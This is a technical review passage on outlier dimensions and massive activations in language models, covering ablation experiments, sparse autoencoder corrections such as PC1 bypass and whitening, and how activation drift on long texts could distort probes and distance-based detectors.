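In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled two outlier dimensions in BERT-base by zeroing their LayerNorm gains and biases in all 12 layers. This changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters and raised its cross-entropy from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random dimensions instead raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, disabling two outlier dimensions raised cross-entropy from 1.99 to 7.85.

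The researchers also fine-tuned BERT on a set of language-understanding tasks. Disabling the two dimensions after fine-tuning lowered the scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points. Disabling them beforehand lowered the scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the model can learn most of these tasks without them. Retraining can similarly weaken the dependence on massive activations described earlier.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs. Average accuracy on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. The size of a token's value in these dimensions also correlated with the token's frequency in the pretraining data. With the dimensions disabled, BERT's strong attention to special tokens and punctuation largely disappeared in the example they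 plotted. Outlier dimensions in BERT therefore seem to support something like an attention sink, even though they are large on many tokens.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence for newer models in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and had them predict the next token. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median magnitude was in the top 1% of all values in the last layer, and then set those dimensions to zero.

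| Model | Dimensions zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Distinct tokens predicted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |
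| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |

Zeroing as many random dimensions as there were outlier dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions push predictions toward common words such as "the" and "in". Without these dimensions, the models predicted a wider variety of tokens and were wrong more often. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages.

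Puccetti and colleagues had found the reverse in BERT, which predicted common words more often once its outliers were removed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in model type and definitions may explain this. OPT and Gemma barely needed their outlier dimensions, and Timkey and van Schijndel likewise found that zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. A dimension's size therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects a model's predictions.

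These experiments changed the running model. Deleting a coordinate from a saved copy of the hidden states leaves the model intact and removes only the information the readout could have drawn from that coordinate. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested how much information one dimension can hold. They fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks, then tried to classify with one threshold on the single dimension with the most variance.

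| Model | Average score, full model | Average score, one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 |
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 |
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 |

The averages don't show how much results varied between tasks. Pythia-410M's score didn't drop on one task, but on another it fell from 71.88 to 47.66, which is worse than guessing. On a question-answering task, BERT's largest outlier dimension was a poor classifier, while its fifth largest did almost as well as the whole model.

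Deleting outlier dimensions from a fine-tuned GPT-2 could thus remove much of the signal a probe needs. This may not hold for models that have not been fine-tuned, because fine-tuning trains a model to make the classes easy to separate and may have put the label information in these dimensions.

### Excluding tokens or removing a direction

A gentler correction is to clip the coordinate, which limits its influence without removing it. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips the five dimensions with the most variance to within three standard deviations of the mean. This preserves ordinary variation, but it helps little if sink tokens have inflated the standard deviation.

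Delisle and Tan ran the most detailed comparison of corrections, using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use these features to detect concepts and to steer models. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that used 64 features per token on the middle layers of ten models, using texts of up to 128 tokens. They first checked how much of the variance lay along the top principal component.

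| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with opening marker | 96.59% | 2.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without opening marker | 98.24% | 91.25% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |

Excluding the first token works for GPT-2 and for Llama with its marker. It helps little with the other models, presumably because later tokens also have massive activations.

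The top component makes an autoencoder seem more accurate than it is. If the component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total error is

$$E_{\text{total}}=w_1E_1+(1-w_1)E_{\text{rest}},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_{\text{rest}}$ are the unexplained shares of the variance along that component and outside it. The autoencoders rebuilt the top component almost perfectly, so the total error was about $(1-w_1)E_{\text{rest}}$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of all variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the top component.

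The component also affected which features seemed important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart when they retrained the autoencoder from another random start. Different runs had rebuilt the same dominant direction from different combinations of features. In GPT-2, penalizing large feature values, which favors a single well-aligned feature over such combinations, raised the share of top features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%.

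Their main correction, *PC1 bypass*, subtracts the top principal component before training and adds it back to the output, so the language model still receives the massive activations it needs. In the affected models, it raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The next table compares bypass with other corrections on all tokens. It reports the language model's cross-entropy when the autoencoder's output replaces the original hidden state.

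| Correction | GPT-2: error outside top component | GPT-2: cross-entropy | Qwen-2.5-7B: error outside top component | Qwen-2.5-7B: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| PC1 bypass | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Scaling each token to the same norm, after subtracting its mean | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Excluding high-norm tokens from training | 7,687% | 5.320 | 25,329% | 2.866 |
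| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 |

Training an autoencoder without the high-norm tokens greatly increases its overall error, but almost all of the increase is on those tokens. On the remaining tokens, error fell slightly for GPT-2, from 13.6% to 13.4%, but rose for Qwen, from 27.8% to 34.3%. An autoencoder trained without sink tokens can work well on ordinary tokens, but its reconstructions shouldn't replace the hidden states of sinks.

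The same applies to Qwen Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Qwen3-8B whose developers left extreme tokens out of training. At layer 18, removing 0.82% of tokens from the evaluation, or about one per 128-token text, reduced the top component's share of variance from 99.10% to 2.54%.

Actual readouts benefited less. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 features for four text-classification tasks. Bypass changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, and individual changes ranged from −2.44 to +3.13 points.

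They also tested steering by changing five features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original top-50 ranking, steering never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding features aligned with the top component from the ranking raised success to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively, without retraining, though two of the three rates are still low. In Gemma-2-2B, where the top component is weaker, success stayed at 64–65% under every method.

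### Whitening

*Whitening* goes further than standardizing because it also removes correlations between dimensions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, with eigenvectors in the columns of $U$ and eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, the whitened state is

$$z=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}(h-\mu).$$

Every direction then has a variance of 1, so no outlier dimension can dominate.

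Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, compared autoencoders with and without whitening in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained a ReLU design, which penalizes the total size of the features, and a Top-K design, which keeps a fixed number of features per token. The probing score is the average accuracy of single-feature classifiers across 35 tasks.

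| Design | Probing accuracy | Variance explained | Preservation of the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.7% to 81.2% | 81.3% to 77.2% | 0.980 to 0.954 |
| Top-K | 75.4% to 80.9% | 83.7% to 79.4% | 0.990 to 0.968 |

Whitening thus improved detection but made reconstruction less faithful. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction worsened because whitening gives noisy directions as much importance as informative ones. On a test of removing unwanted associations, such as those between gender and profession, whitening raised the ReLU score from 0.176 to 0.271 but did not significantly change the Top-K score.

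The gain in probing probably has little to do with outlier dimensions in particular. Whitening rescales every direction, while Delisle and Tan removed only the dominant one, and their probes barely changed. The two studies used different tasks and numbers of features, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Corrections on long texts

None of the studies cited here tests whether these corrections keep a probe, a concept direction or a steering vector reliable on long texts. Timkey and van Schijndel used inputs of 128 tokens, Macocco and colleagues used 100 words, and Delisle and Tan trained on at most 128 tokens.

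Delisle and Tan did evaluate one published autoencoder for Pythia-160M on texts of up to 2,049 tokens, about the model's trained length.

| Text length | Variance along top component | Total error | Error outside top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The autoencoder's total error rose fivefold on longer texts, but its error outside the top component fell slightly, so the rise may not mean that the autoencoder fails on them. Longer texts contain fewer sink tokens per ordinary token, so the top component, which is easy to rebuild, makes up less of the total. The longest inputs were also shorter documents joined together, so they don't show how hidden states change within one long document.

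Standardizing or whitening with statistics from short texts could make drift worse. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and drifts by 3 in a long text. This 10% drift is a shift of six standard deviations, whereas a 10% drift in an ordinary coordinate with a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation is a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

Detectors that measure distance from normal behavior are especially vulnerable to these distortions. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes a detector that whitens only the $k$ directions with the most variance and uses the squared length of the result. With $k=10$, normal hidden states have an average squared length of 10 after whitening. Suppose one of those directions has a standard deviation of 1 before whitening. If hidden states drift by 3 along it as a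 text gets longer, the average squared length rises by 9, so a harmless text could look abnormal just because it is long.

Calculating the mean separately for each range of positions would remove drift that all texts share. It would also hide a real change that tends to come late in a text, such as a model's growing tendency to repeat itself.
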